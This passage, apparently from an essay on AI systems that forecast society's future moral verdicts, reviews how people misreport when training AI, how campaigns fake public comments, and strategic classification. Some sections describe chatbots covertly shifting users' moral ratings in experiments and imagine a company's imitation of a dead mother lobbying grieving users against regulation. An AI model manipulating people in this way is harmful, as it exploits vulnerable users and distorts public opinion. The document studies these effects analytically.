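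In the next five minutes, listeners who had heard about likes and dislikes used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard about listening time. The paper's summary gives the ratio as 1.9, though these averages give 1.8. To vary what people stood to gain, the researchers led half the listeners to expect personal recommendations at the end and the other half to believe that the study was about the general public's tastes. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds.

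Cen and colleagues argue that listeners can't only have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because people who were told only about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing. But the idea of steering fits less well with the finding that the information didn't change behaviour significantly more among listeners who expected recommendations, even though they had more reason to care what the algorithm responded to.

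People who click "like" more often may mean every click, so the survey after the experiment gives better evidence of false signals. In it, the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life, and about 47% of the answers clearly described doing so. That figure is rough because the question encouraged people to say yes, and because the researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers ten times and the results varied widely between runs.

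Some people said they avoid liking songs they enjoy so that they don't get too many similar ones. They are concealing their preferences without having seen a formula for it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. The rating misstated their opinion of the song, but it accurately reflected what they wanted to hear. Someone who thinks the chatbots belong at level 6 but sees the level stuck at 3 might similarly report 10 and not feel that they had lied.

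### When the AI predicts the person teaching it

The algorithm in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) came closer to forecasting verdicts than the music player, which learned people's tastes, or the AI in the ultimatum game, which learned how to make offers. The researchers paired up 322 students and let one in each pair choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, while the other had no say. The algorithm then predicted which division the chooser would pick in a new case, and carried it out. The choosers knew all this beforehand. Their pay depended equally on the algorithm's decision and on one of their own 30 choices, picked at random.

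Some choosers learned that their choices would also help train an AI that would divide money between two future participants. They were no more generous than the rest, even when they would receive half of whatever went to the future participant in the chooser's role. But choosers became fairer when there was an even chance that they would receive half of the other future participant's money instead. Klockmann and colleagues find this change too large for self-interest alone to explain.

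Each version had only 30 to 34 choosers, so the study could easily have missed a modest concern for future people. Everyone also knew they were training an AI, so the study can't show whether this knowledge changed their behaviour, as it did in the ultimatum game.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied how many people trained the AI in a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. Choosers were more selfish when they were one of a hundred sources of training data, or even one of two, than when they were the only one. The researchers attributed this to a weaker sense of responsibility. Sole trainers were about as generous when the AI's decision affected only strangers as when it affected themselves, so a change in what they stood to earn doesn't seem to be the reason.

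This complicates the argument that a slight dislike of lying keeps ordinary people honest in large surveys. If guilt about lying weakens in larger groups, as generosity did in this experiment, that deterrent shrinks along with the gain from a lie. The experiment measured selfishness rather than lying, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Experiments on moral judgments are rarer. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues asked people 14 questions and then gave them a random assessment of their moral values, presented as the work of an AI. Participants then chose between 20 pairs of patients who might receive a kidney. Those who had read that they would care more about life expectancy favoured patients with more years to live. The assessment influenced participants' judgments, but they weren't trying to steer an AI. If the AI in the chatbot case told the widower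 what it expected him to think, his next rating would partly reflect that prediction.

### False reports or moral standards

Someone who normally accepts $2 out of $10, but rejects it when teaching an AI, may be misrepresenting how they bargain. Or they may be showing the AI what they think is right, and normally accept $2 only because it is better than nothing. Treiman and colleagues lean towards the first reading, warning that people's behaviour during training need not match their ordinary preferences.

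People's ordinary behaviour is the better evidence if the AI has to predict how they bargain, but what they deliberately teach it may be better evidence if it has to predict what they will endorse. A widow might talk to an imitation of her husband every evening and still rate the chatbots at 3, because she wishes she had never started. An AI that learned only from those conversations would conclude that she wanted few limits.

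Two tests would help separate the readings. One is to ask people privately, before anyone mentions an AI, for the lowest offer they consider fair. If someone says $3 and then rejects $3 when training the AI, they are asking for more than they consider fair. The other is to change what the AI does with the answers. Suppose it always offers a dollar more than the least a person has accepted. Someone who thinks $4 is fair and wants the AI to offer it should now accept $3, while someone who is only showing the AI their standard would still reject $3.

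Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three experiments similar to the second test, except that the AI was learning how to *respond* to offers that the participants, or other people, would make later. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers. People rejected unfair offers anyway. This is evidence against selfish calculation, but they may still have been steering the AI on principle, because a person who wanted to teach it to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them.

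Other results are evidence against steering of any kind. A strategic misreporter would stop rejecting unfair offers once the AI no longer mattered, but people still rejected them after the training had ended, and also when nobody was going to meet the AI. According to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about motives. In the article, Kool suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the consequences.

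In the second experiment of 2023, people training an AI also accepted fewer of the offers that the researchers had classed as fair, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4. They may have been exaggerating by demanding more than they thought fair, or they may have had a higher standard of fairness than the researchers. There was no such difference in the first experiment.

None of this shows how the founder would behave. Rejecting a low offer usually teaches the AI to be both fairer and more generous to people in the same position as its trainer, so it serves the trainer's conscience and self-interest alike. The founder believes the right answer is 6, but the company's profits depend on a higher number. People who act fairly even when it costs them 0.6 of a cent might not do so in the founder's position.

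Some people may have no settled view to misreport. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers, a common way of collecting data to train chatbots. The researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices, and 39 people detected none of the swaps. The task concerned unfamiliar text, and people probably hold their views about the dead more firmly. Still, if someone's rating rises from 6 to 8 when they know it will steer an AI, they may be forming an opinion on the spot rather than lying.

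### Answers that express loyalty

People sometimes give survey answers they don't believe, even when no AI is involved. Political scientists call this *expressive responding*, and have studied it mostly with factual questions that divide American parties. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which contained more people. The 2009 photograph plainly did, but 15% of Trump voters chose the 2017 one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. It is hard to believe that so many people misread the pictures.

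Paying people for correct answers can reduce such misreporting. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers made one party or the other look good. Small payments for correct answers shrank the gap between the parties' answers by about 60% in one experiment. When the researchers also paid people for saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. In *You Cannot be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna found that payment narrowed partisan differences on questions about the economy.

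Other researchers think most partisan answers are sincere. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, tried several ways of discouraging expressive answers about two political rumours, including the claim that Obama is a Muslim, but hardly anyone changed their answer. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, found that much of the gap between partisans' answers remained when people could earn money for accuracy and look up the answer, partly because people preferred sources friendly to their own side.

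The size of the effect probably depends on the question. A person who half-remembers whether unemployment rose can easily choose the answer that favours their party, and a dollar may be enough to make them reconsider, but someone who has believed a rumour for years is already answering sincerely. Paying for correct answers may also make people seem more insincere than they are, since a respondent who wants the dollar may give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, whatever they believe.

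Moral ratings are harder to test this way because no one can mark them as correct, so the churchgoer who answers 0 out of loyalty can't earn a dollar for the right answer. The party studies therefore don't estimate how many people would answer out of loyalty in the chatbot case. They do suggest caution about treating an ordinary survey as the honest baseline. If the churchgoer answers 0 whether or not an AI will use the answer, comparing the two answers won't reveal the misreport.

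### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment in which participants were told that an AI would act on a forecast of their future moral verdict. Klockmann and colleagues came closest, but their algorithm predicted a choice about money that the participant might have made minutes later.

People have more to misreport when the AI forecasts their views further ahead. If it acts on a forecast of the founder's views in ten years, the founder can create a false trend by misstating past views as well as present ones. A believer who feels their opposition weakening has a reason to hide it. Honest people may struggle too, because when asked what they will think in ten years, they can easily say what they hope to think.

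Researchers could start with forecasts one year ahead. They could ask people to rate the chatbots, telling some that the AI will act on those ratings and others that it will act on a forecast of their views. They could then ask everyone again after the AI has acted, when nothing depends on the answer. Because habits lasted so long in the ultimatum game, the study would also need people who had never heard of the AI.

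## How advocacy groups can move the forecast

In these experiments, each person controlled only their own answers. An advocacy group, such as a trade association, a charity or a church, can influence thousands of people's answers at once and can move a forecast in ways that no individual can.

### What a group can do that one person cannot

A group can coordinate what its members report. In the earlier example of a poll of 98 people, one false "yes" raised the level by only a tenth of a point, while the founder wanted it a whole point higher than the evidence supported. A trade association with thirty members in that poll, all of whom have seen the chatbots do harm, could raise the level by exactly one point by asking ten of them to say "yes" anyway. The other twenty could tell the truth. A group can also stick to a plan for longer than individuals can. To create a false trend by hiding support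 in 2026 and revealing it in 2036, people have to remember for ten years what they agreed, and an organisation with a mailing list can remind them.

An advocacy group can move the forecast without any lies by influencing who responds. Suppose the AI opens an online consultation, and the 1,000 people who hear of it give an average rating of 5. A chatbot company then emails the link to 100,000 satisfied customers, and 2% of them respond with honest ratings that average 8. The overall average rises to 7. A check for false reports would find nothing, because everyone meant what they said. The problem is *self-selection*, which means that people who choose to respond differ from people who don't.

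A group can also submit reports under other people's names, so one employee with a list of names can have more influence than all the residents of a small town. Some aggregation rules, such as taking the median, limit the influence of any single report, but the result still moves if enough of the reports are fake.

Supplying people with ready-made arguments is usually legitimate, but it changes how much a forecaster can learn from their reports. A thousand sincere people may send the same form letter, whose reasons all come from one author. Strimling and colleagues' forecasts depend on which side people associate with arguments such as fairness. Someone who has heard for months that the chatbots exploit the bereaved will sincerely tick fairness as an argument against the chatbots.

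If the forecasting model includes a language model, groups can also try to influence the forecast by publishing articles, reviews and comments. Language models learn about opinion partly from published text, so a group may hope the model will treat this material as the views of the public. Even when no one is trying to mislead, text is a weak guide to how many people hold a view, because people who write about a subject are seldom typical of those who don't.

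### How large a coalition has to be

Voting theory gives a rough idea of how many people a campaign needs. Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, studied rules under which each vote adds to a set of scores and only the order of the totals decides the outcome. They knew of no commonly studied voting rule that works differently. With *n* voters, a coalition much smaller than the square root of *n* can almost never change the result, while one much larger than the square root can almost always make any option win, even if the coalition is a tiny fraction of the electorate. For a million voters, the square root is 1,000, or 0.1% of the voters.

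A simple case with two options shows where the square root comes from. If a million people vote on whether to allow the chatbots, and each is equally likely to vote either way, most of the random differences cancel out and the winning margin is typically around a thousand votes, the square root of a million. A campaign that adds 100 votes to one side raises its chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Adding 1,000 raises it to 84%, and 3,000 to 99.9%.

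*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proved that a coalition's power generally rises gradually like this. Some computer scientists had hoped that voting rules could make successful manipulation too hard to compute. The hardest computing problems often occur at sudden jumps, so the gradual rise suggests that a complicated rule offers little protection in practice.

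The theorem depends on strong conditions. In the version Mossel and colleagues use, people vote independently and with the same probabilities, every ranking of the options has some chance of appearing on a ballot, and every option keeps a real chance of winning however many people vote. The last condition requires a close vote. If each of the million voters has a 52% chance of favouring a ban, the ban leads by about 40,000 votes, and a thousand extra votes against it will almost certainly not change the result.

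Unlike a vote, an average has no winner that a small group could change, and the thousand exaggerators in the earlier example moved an average of a million ratings by only 0.003 of a point. If individual ratings typically lie about 3 points from the average, a shift that small is no larger than the chance variation between samples. But it can still matter if the decision rule has a threshold. For example, if the AI allows the chatbots only when the average is above 5, and honest ratings would put it at 4.999, raising the average by 0.003 would change the decision.

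A rule that changes the level gradually gives campaigns less of a target than a threshold does. A designer who needs a threshold can still calculate how many reports would have to differ to change what the AI does. Election auditors use a similar number, the margin of victory, to check whether errors could have changed a result.

### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press article by Arbel (2021).

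| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Firms working for a broadband industry group | over 8.5 million | for repeal |
| A 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | against repeal |
| Unidentified | over 1.6 million | against repeal |

The industry group was Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast. It spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents a comment. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it hired six *lead generators*, companies that were supposed to attract supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Arbel says the firms instead copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online.

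The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But it said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. Three of the firms that produced the comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

The fake comments on the two sides would have needed different checks. According to HuffPost, the industry's fake comments used real people's names, while those supporting net neutrality used software-generated names and addresses. Checking names against a population register would expose most of the invented people. Real names would pass that check, so catching those fakes would require asking the people named whether they had commented.

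The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments can't have persuaded it by their numbers, because more of them opposed the repeal than supported it. Internal documents suggest that the industry campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Someone looking for cover has usually decided already, so the comments may have made the repeal easier to defend without changing any official's mind.

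An AI that counted comments would have been easier to mislead. If 80% of the roughly 4 million genuine comments opposed the repeal, adding the fakes would have lowered that figure to 57% and made the public look almost evenly divided. Fakes on opposite sides pull the result towards their own ratio instead of cancelling out.

### The emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold, and that the agency expected the rules to save about 2,500 lives. The agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The board rejected them by 7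 votes to 5.

The emails came through CiviClick, which sells software for letter-writing campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California's gas utility, but he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, also reports that CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region.

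Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the emails. Only five replied. Two confirmed sending a message, and three knew nothing about it.

The 60% found among the five replies is a weak estimate of the share of all the emails that were fake. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because people who never wrote might be more likely to reply, out of alarm, or less likely, because they took the message for spam. Of the 172 people contacted, anywhere from 3 to 170 could have had no knowledge of the emails. The agency said it could not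 draw a definite conclusion. At the same response rate, it would have had to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 replies.

No one has established that AI wrote the emails either. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform, and early coverage treated the comments as AI-generated. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote. Whether the person named on an email agreed with it matters more to a forecaster than whether AI wrote it.

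The effect on the vote is also uncertain. The *Los Angeles Times*, citing people inside the agency, reported that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, since most items on the board's agenda attract only a handful of comments. Klink said the emails had made a massive difference, but he was speaking in a sponsored article and had reason to advertise his success.

The board had other reasons to hesitate. GovTech notes that a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many opponents worried about cost. If one of the seven members who voted against the rules had switched, the vote would have tied, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But we can't know how the board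 would have voted without the emails.

A campaign can also be much smaller. In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators were considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company paid by the Bay Area Council, a business group, sent at least 85 of the letters urging regulators to study the costs first. Where few people normally write, 85 letters can look like a public outcry. Staff recommended a one-year delay, though it isn't clear that the letters caused it.

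### What lawmakers did in 2026

California responded with a law, SB 1159. It passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026), and the Governor approved it on 30 September (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). As first introduced, the bill stated that terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in several public participation laws do not include AI systems (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1159*, 2026).

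The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, explained the motive in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Writing to an official used to take effort, which showed that people cared. If AI removes that effort, officials can no longer tell what matters to the public. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that AI also makes it easier for real people to take part, for instance by helping them draft comments. Excluding AI systems from the public wouldn't settle the main question in the South Coast case, which is whether real people had agreed to the emails sent in their names.

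The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a draft bill from June, would require federal agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. This check would stop a program that submits millions of comments by itself, but not a paid worker who pastes in stolen names. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish a single copy of each form letter with the number of people who sent it. The draft leaves them free to decide how much weight to give that number.

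### Changing verdicts instead of faking them

A fake comment doesn't change anyone's opinion, so it makes the forecast less accurate. Successful persuasion, like the grief counsellor's, does change opinions, and a forecast that ignored it could be wrong.

Chatbots make it cheap to persuade people one at a time, and the companies in the invented case would be unusually well placed to do it because their products talk for hours with bereaved people while imitating someone they loved. A company could have the imitation of a dead mother mention now and then how sad it would be if the government restricted such conversations.

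Two experiments from 2026 suggest that chatbots can shift moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they spent five minutes with a chatbot. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change their rating without telling them, arguing for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

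Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the wrongs that participants hadn't discussed barely changed.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so the shift in ratings could also be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme answers to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question twice. The comparison group's stable average doesn't rule this out, because high and low ratings could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out. Even so, the comparison with chats about pets can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes.

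In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the first problem by randomly assigning people to chatbots with opposite aims. In their first study, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot. One version argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. Each group moved towards its chatbot's way of thinking. Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by almost 1 in how strongly they favoured outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.5 and 0.7.

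A second study, with 274 Americans, tested whether such shifts carry over to politics. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce and that the chatbot had not mentioned, including compulsory organ donation, restrictions on guns and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening people's attachment to moral rules, reduced their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based chatbot had no such effect. The researchers suggest that people who think in terms of rules are wary of any new policy because introducing it feels like doing something wrong, whereas leaving things alone does not. These estimates cover only the effect that works through moral leanings, so they don't show how far total support fell.

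If the same holds for chatbots that imitate the dead, a persuader could shift the forecast without mentioning the chatbots. The direction of the shift might depend on the survey's wording. People who had become warier of new policies would presumably object to whichever policy the survey presented as new, whether that was a ban or unrestricted sales.

### Whether to count a changed judgment

An AI that predicts what society will endorse in 2046 has to predict whether people will still hold a judgment and whether others will come to share it, regardless of how they came by it. The experiments lasted only weeks. If the differences between Lyu and colleagues' two groups kept shrinking at the same pace, at most about 2% of them would remain after another six months. But they could also level off, and two measurements can't show which will happen. The forecaster should interview the same people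 again after several months and include in the forecast only the part of a shift that lasts. If the AI relaxed the limits before then, the relaxed limits could themselves sustain an opinion that would otherwise have faded.

How people formed a judgment does matter if the AI is predicting what they would think after more reflection. A widow who supports the chatbots because an imitation of her husband kept praising them might reject that view if she learned that the company had planned the praise. The forecaster could tell her what the company did, let her hear the other side and ask again. This test is flawed, since people who learn they were manipulated may overcorrect out of anger. It is still better than discarding every judgment that followed a campaign, which would also exclude the views of people whom the grief counsellor had convinced with good evidence.

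If the AI counts every lasting change in people's moral verdicts, whoever can afford the most persuasion gets more influence. A chatbot company can talk to millions of customers every evening, while a counsellor can talk to only a few people. But an AI that discounted persuasion it considered unfair would have to decide which arguments people should be allowed to hear, and its designers would probably disagree about that as much as the public disagrees about the chatbots.

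### Why a forecaster still needs advocacy groups

Advocacy groups often know things that a survey of the public would miss. If one adult in 500 has used a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about two users. A hospice charity that has supported 400 such users can describe harms and benefits that the other 998 people in the sample may never have thought about.

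Groups can also speak for people who rarely answer surveys or attend meetings. In Planning Magazine, the planner Kelly Hickler points out that online comments let officials hear from people with caring responsibilities, shift work or disabilities. A survey of adults also leaves out children, even though someone who is eight in 2026 will be an adult member of the society whose verdict the AI is predicting. A children's charity could at least report how children react to the voice of a dead grandparent, though it might present its own opinions as theirs.

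Organising people isn't dishonest in itself. A nurse who works nights may sign a form letter because it says what she thinks and she has no time to write her own. Klink defended the South Coast campaign by saying it told residents about high costs that the agency had failed to explain. That is a reasonable defence if most of the 20,000 people really agreed to the emails, although Takemura reports that the gas utility and its allies had spread misleading information about the rules.

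Safeguards can also drive honest people away. Hickler warns that some will not comment if they have to give personal details that might leak, and suggests asking for little more than a postcode. This would deter a careless faker but not a company that has bought a list of addresses.

### Counting submissions, weighing reasons and sampling

Counting submissions is the easiest way to use them, but the count can be a poor measure of public opinion. In 2026, New Mexico received 17,419 comments on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a planned data centre. *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns* (Bowling, 2026) reports the state Attorney General's finding that about 60% were copies of one letter supporting the project, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700 or so, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses.

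Supporters lead by about two to one in number of comments and by hundreds to one in number of internet addresses, but neither figure measures opinion. Some residents said their names had appeared on supportive comments without permission after they spoke to canvassers. The 17 addresses look suspicious, but a campaign website that forwards messages for thousands of sincere members could produce the same pattern. The Attorney General said his findings did not establish who was responsible for any particular comment, and he asked the agency to mark the suspect ones as unverified.

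Weighing the reasons in submissions makes volume less useful, because ten thousand copies of a letter contain no more reasons than one. A single submission from the hospice charity could then matter more than all of them. But this method favours people who write well or can pay someone who does. It also depends on recognising copies, which is harder when software words each letter differently. And a reason can be good without many people accepting it. A philosopher's excellent objection to the chatbots might still fail to persuade the public in 2046.

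A random sample deals best with self-selection, because the forecaster chooses whom to ask. Even if each of the 20,000 emails in the South Coast case had come sincerely from a different resident, the senders would make up only about 0.12% of the district's 17 million residents, and a random sample of 1,000 residents would include about one of them. A sample that size measures support for a policy to within about 3 percentage points. To shift the result much, a campaign would have to change the minds of a large part of the population or guess whom the forecaster was going to ask.

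Self-selection can return if many of the chosen people don't answer. Suppose 40% of the public want few limits on the chatbots, and a campaign makes its supporters keener to respond, so that 20% of them answer the survey compared with 15% of everyone else. The overall response rate is then 17%, the same as in the 2021 wave of the General Social Survey, and support appears to be 47%. Interviewing more people at the same response rates wouldn't correct this. The forecaster would do better to ask fewer people and spend the money saved on persuading the reluctant ones to answer. Random sampling also doesn't give people a new reason to be honest, so the founder would still report 10 if the survey picked him.

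The methods work better together. The forecaster can read submissions to find arguments and facts it had missed, without counting how often they appear, and then test the new ones on a random sample of people. Suppose the hospice charity reports that some mourners stop seeing their friends. Half the sample could read that claim, along with any evidence against it, before rating the chatbots, and the other half could rate them without it. The difference between their ratings shows how much the claim sways people who did not volunteer to hear it.

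## Choosing evidence that is hard to fake

A forecaster that can't stop people from lying can still ask for evidence that is harder to fake. A diary of a year's conversations with an imitation of a dead husband is harder to fake than a click on 10 because it takes far longer to produce, but fewer honest people will supply one. A designer therefore has to weigh the lies that a request prevents against the honest evidence it loses.

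### Rules that people can see and respond to

Computer scientists study this trade-off under the name *strategic classification*. A decision-maker announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people. People then spend time, effort or money changing whatever the rule is based on, and a sensible decision-maker anticipates these changes when choosing the rule.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to choose its pupils. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

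In the model, someone whose true features are *x* (50 books, say) can present features *y* (100 books) at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*). The rule *f* gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. Each person presents

best response = the *y* that makes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible

Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, so someone the rule would reject games it only if they can gain acceptance by giving up less than 2. Someone it would accept anyway does not game it.

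Suppose the AI wants to give extra weight to mourners who have spent substantial time with the chatbots. It asks volunteers for a log of their conversations and accepts anyone with at least 20 hours. Acceptance is worth $200 to each volunteer, so 200 replaces the 2 in the formula. People can lengthen a log by leaving the chatbot running in an empty room. Each added hour costs most of them $20 in fees and trouble, but $50 for those whose contracts charge by the hour. The table compares thresholds of 20 and 29 hours.

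| Volunteers | Number | Real hours | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff who tested the product | 30 | 19 | Add 1 hour ($20) and get in | Need 10 more ($200), so give up |
| Mourners | 30 | 24 | Get in | Add 5 hours ($100) and get in |
| Mourners who pay by the hour | 10 | 24 | Get in | Need 5 more ($250), so give up |
| Mourners who talk to the chatbot daily | 10 | 40 | Get in | Get in |

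Raising the threshold keeps the staff out and cuts the number of mistakes from 30 to 10, but each of those ten mistakes excludes a mourner whom the AI was meant to hear from. No threshold avoids both kinds of mistake, because the staff get in at any threshold below 29 and the mourners who pay by the hour are kept out at any threshold above 27. If those ten mourners would have asked for tighter limits because the bills mount up while they grieve, leaving them out makes the forecast too permissive, even with every company employee excluded.

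Another 30 mourners now have to fake five hours each to prove something true. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define *social burden* as the average cost qualified people would have to pay to get in. Here it rises from zero to $110. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the best rule designed without gaming in mind also imposes a larger burden. They also find that the burden can fall mostly on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap between groups widens as the decision-maker becomes more accurate. Creditworthy Americans already bear such a burden when they try to raise their credit scores by opening credit lines they don't need.

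Evidence can be hard to fake for reasons other than money. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that these reasons include everything that makes a change harder for one group than for another. A widow with an unlimited contract would pay nothing extra to leave her husband's voice talking to an empty room, but she might still find it unbearable.

Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs are simple, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs only the price of the extra books. The problem is intractable for costs in general. On spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming.

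All this assumes that people calculate well. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. In *over-defence*, the decision-maker guards against gaming that never happens. If the company staff had not thought of adding an hour, the threshold of 20 would have caused no mistakes, and raising it to 29 would only have hurt mourners. In *under-defence*, people game more than a calculating person would. Staff who badly feared rejection might fake 15 hours instead of giving up, and pass the higher threshold too. A designer should therefore check a few logs to see how much faking occurs before raising a threshold. The experiments in which many people ignored how an AI would use their answers suggest that over-defence is a real danger with ordinary respondents, though probably not with the founder.

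### Gaming a signal or changing what it measures

Parents who respond to the school's rule by buying books and reading them to their children have changed more than a number. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the prediction without changing the thing predicted, from *improvement*, which changes both for the better.

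Moral forecasting predicts a later verdict. The founder who reports 10 while believing in 6 is gaming, because his answer doesn't change the verdict of 2046. Lasting persuasion does change the verdict, but few people would call it an improvement when it comes from imitations of dead mothers pleading against regulation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "gaming" and "improvement" usually reflect the point of view of whoever runs the system. A forecaster can use the distinction to judge whether the evidence is still accurate, but not whether the influence was acceptable.

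Telling the two apart requires knowing what causes what. Suppose people who have used the chatbots for a year rate them higher than other people do. Long use may make people more favourable, or favourable people may be the ones who keep using them. If the company gives away a million subscriptions, usage will rise in both cases, but support will grow only if use makes people more favourable. An AI that treats usage as a sign of future support would raise its forecast either way. To find out which explanation is right, the AI could offer free subscriptions to a random half of the people who apply for one and compare the two halves' ratings a year later.

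Miller and colleagues prove that any method that reliably finds rules encouraging real change must also solve a problem of discovering causes. But they also show that a rule can encourage real change even when it relies on a symptom, provided that the easiest way to produce the symptom is to change its cause. A diary of a year with the chatbot partly meets this condition, because the easiest way to write a convincing one may be to spend the year with the chatbot.

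People who can either fake a change or really make it will compare the costs. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) gives a condition for when no rule can lead them to choose the real change:

(1 − *βγ*) × cost of real change > cost of gaming

The factor *β* measures how much people care about the future, and *γ* measures how well a real change lasts. Both are below 1. If both are 0.9, people can still prefer real change to gaming as long as it takes less than about 5.3 times as much effort. If there is only one decision, real change has to take less effort than gaming.

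The condition concerns individuals, but it gives a rough idea of what a campaign would do. The fake net neutrality comments cost the broadband industry about 50 cents each. On these figures, a campaign that had to buy new fakes for every survey would consider persuasion only if it cost less than about $2.60 per person. If identity checks raised the price of a fake to $10, that limit would rise to about $53. Checks on fakes therefore push campaigns towards persuasion, which keeps the forecast accurate but again raises the question of whether the AI should follow a persuaded public.

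A stricter rule can have a similar effect. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either improve or manipulate their score. Improvement is harder than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. A firm that expects people to respond to its rule sets a higher threshold, which leads more of them to improve. The model applies to applicants who can study instead of cheating. A respondent who wants to shift a moral rating has nothing comparable to study, so the result helps mainly with qualifications such as experience with the chatbots.

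### Comparing six kinds of evidence

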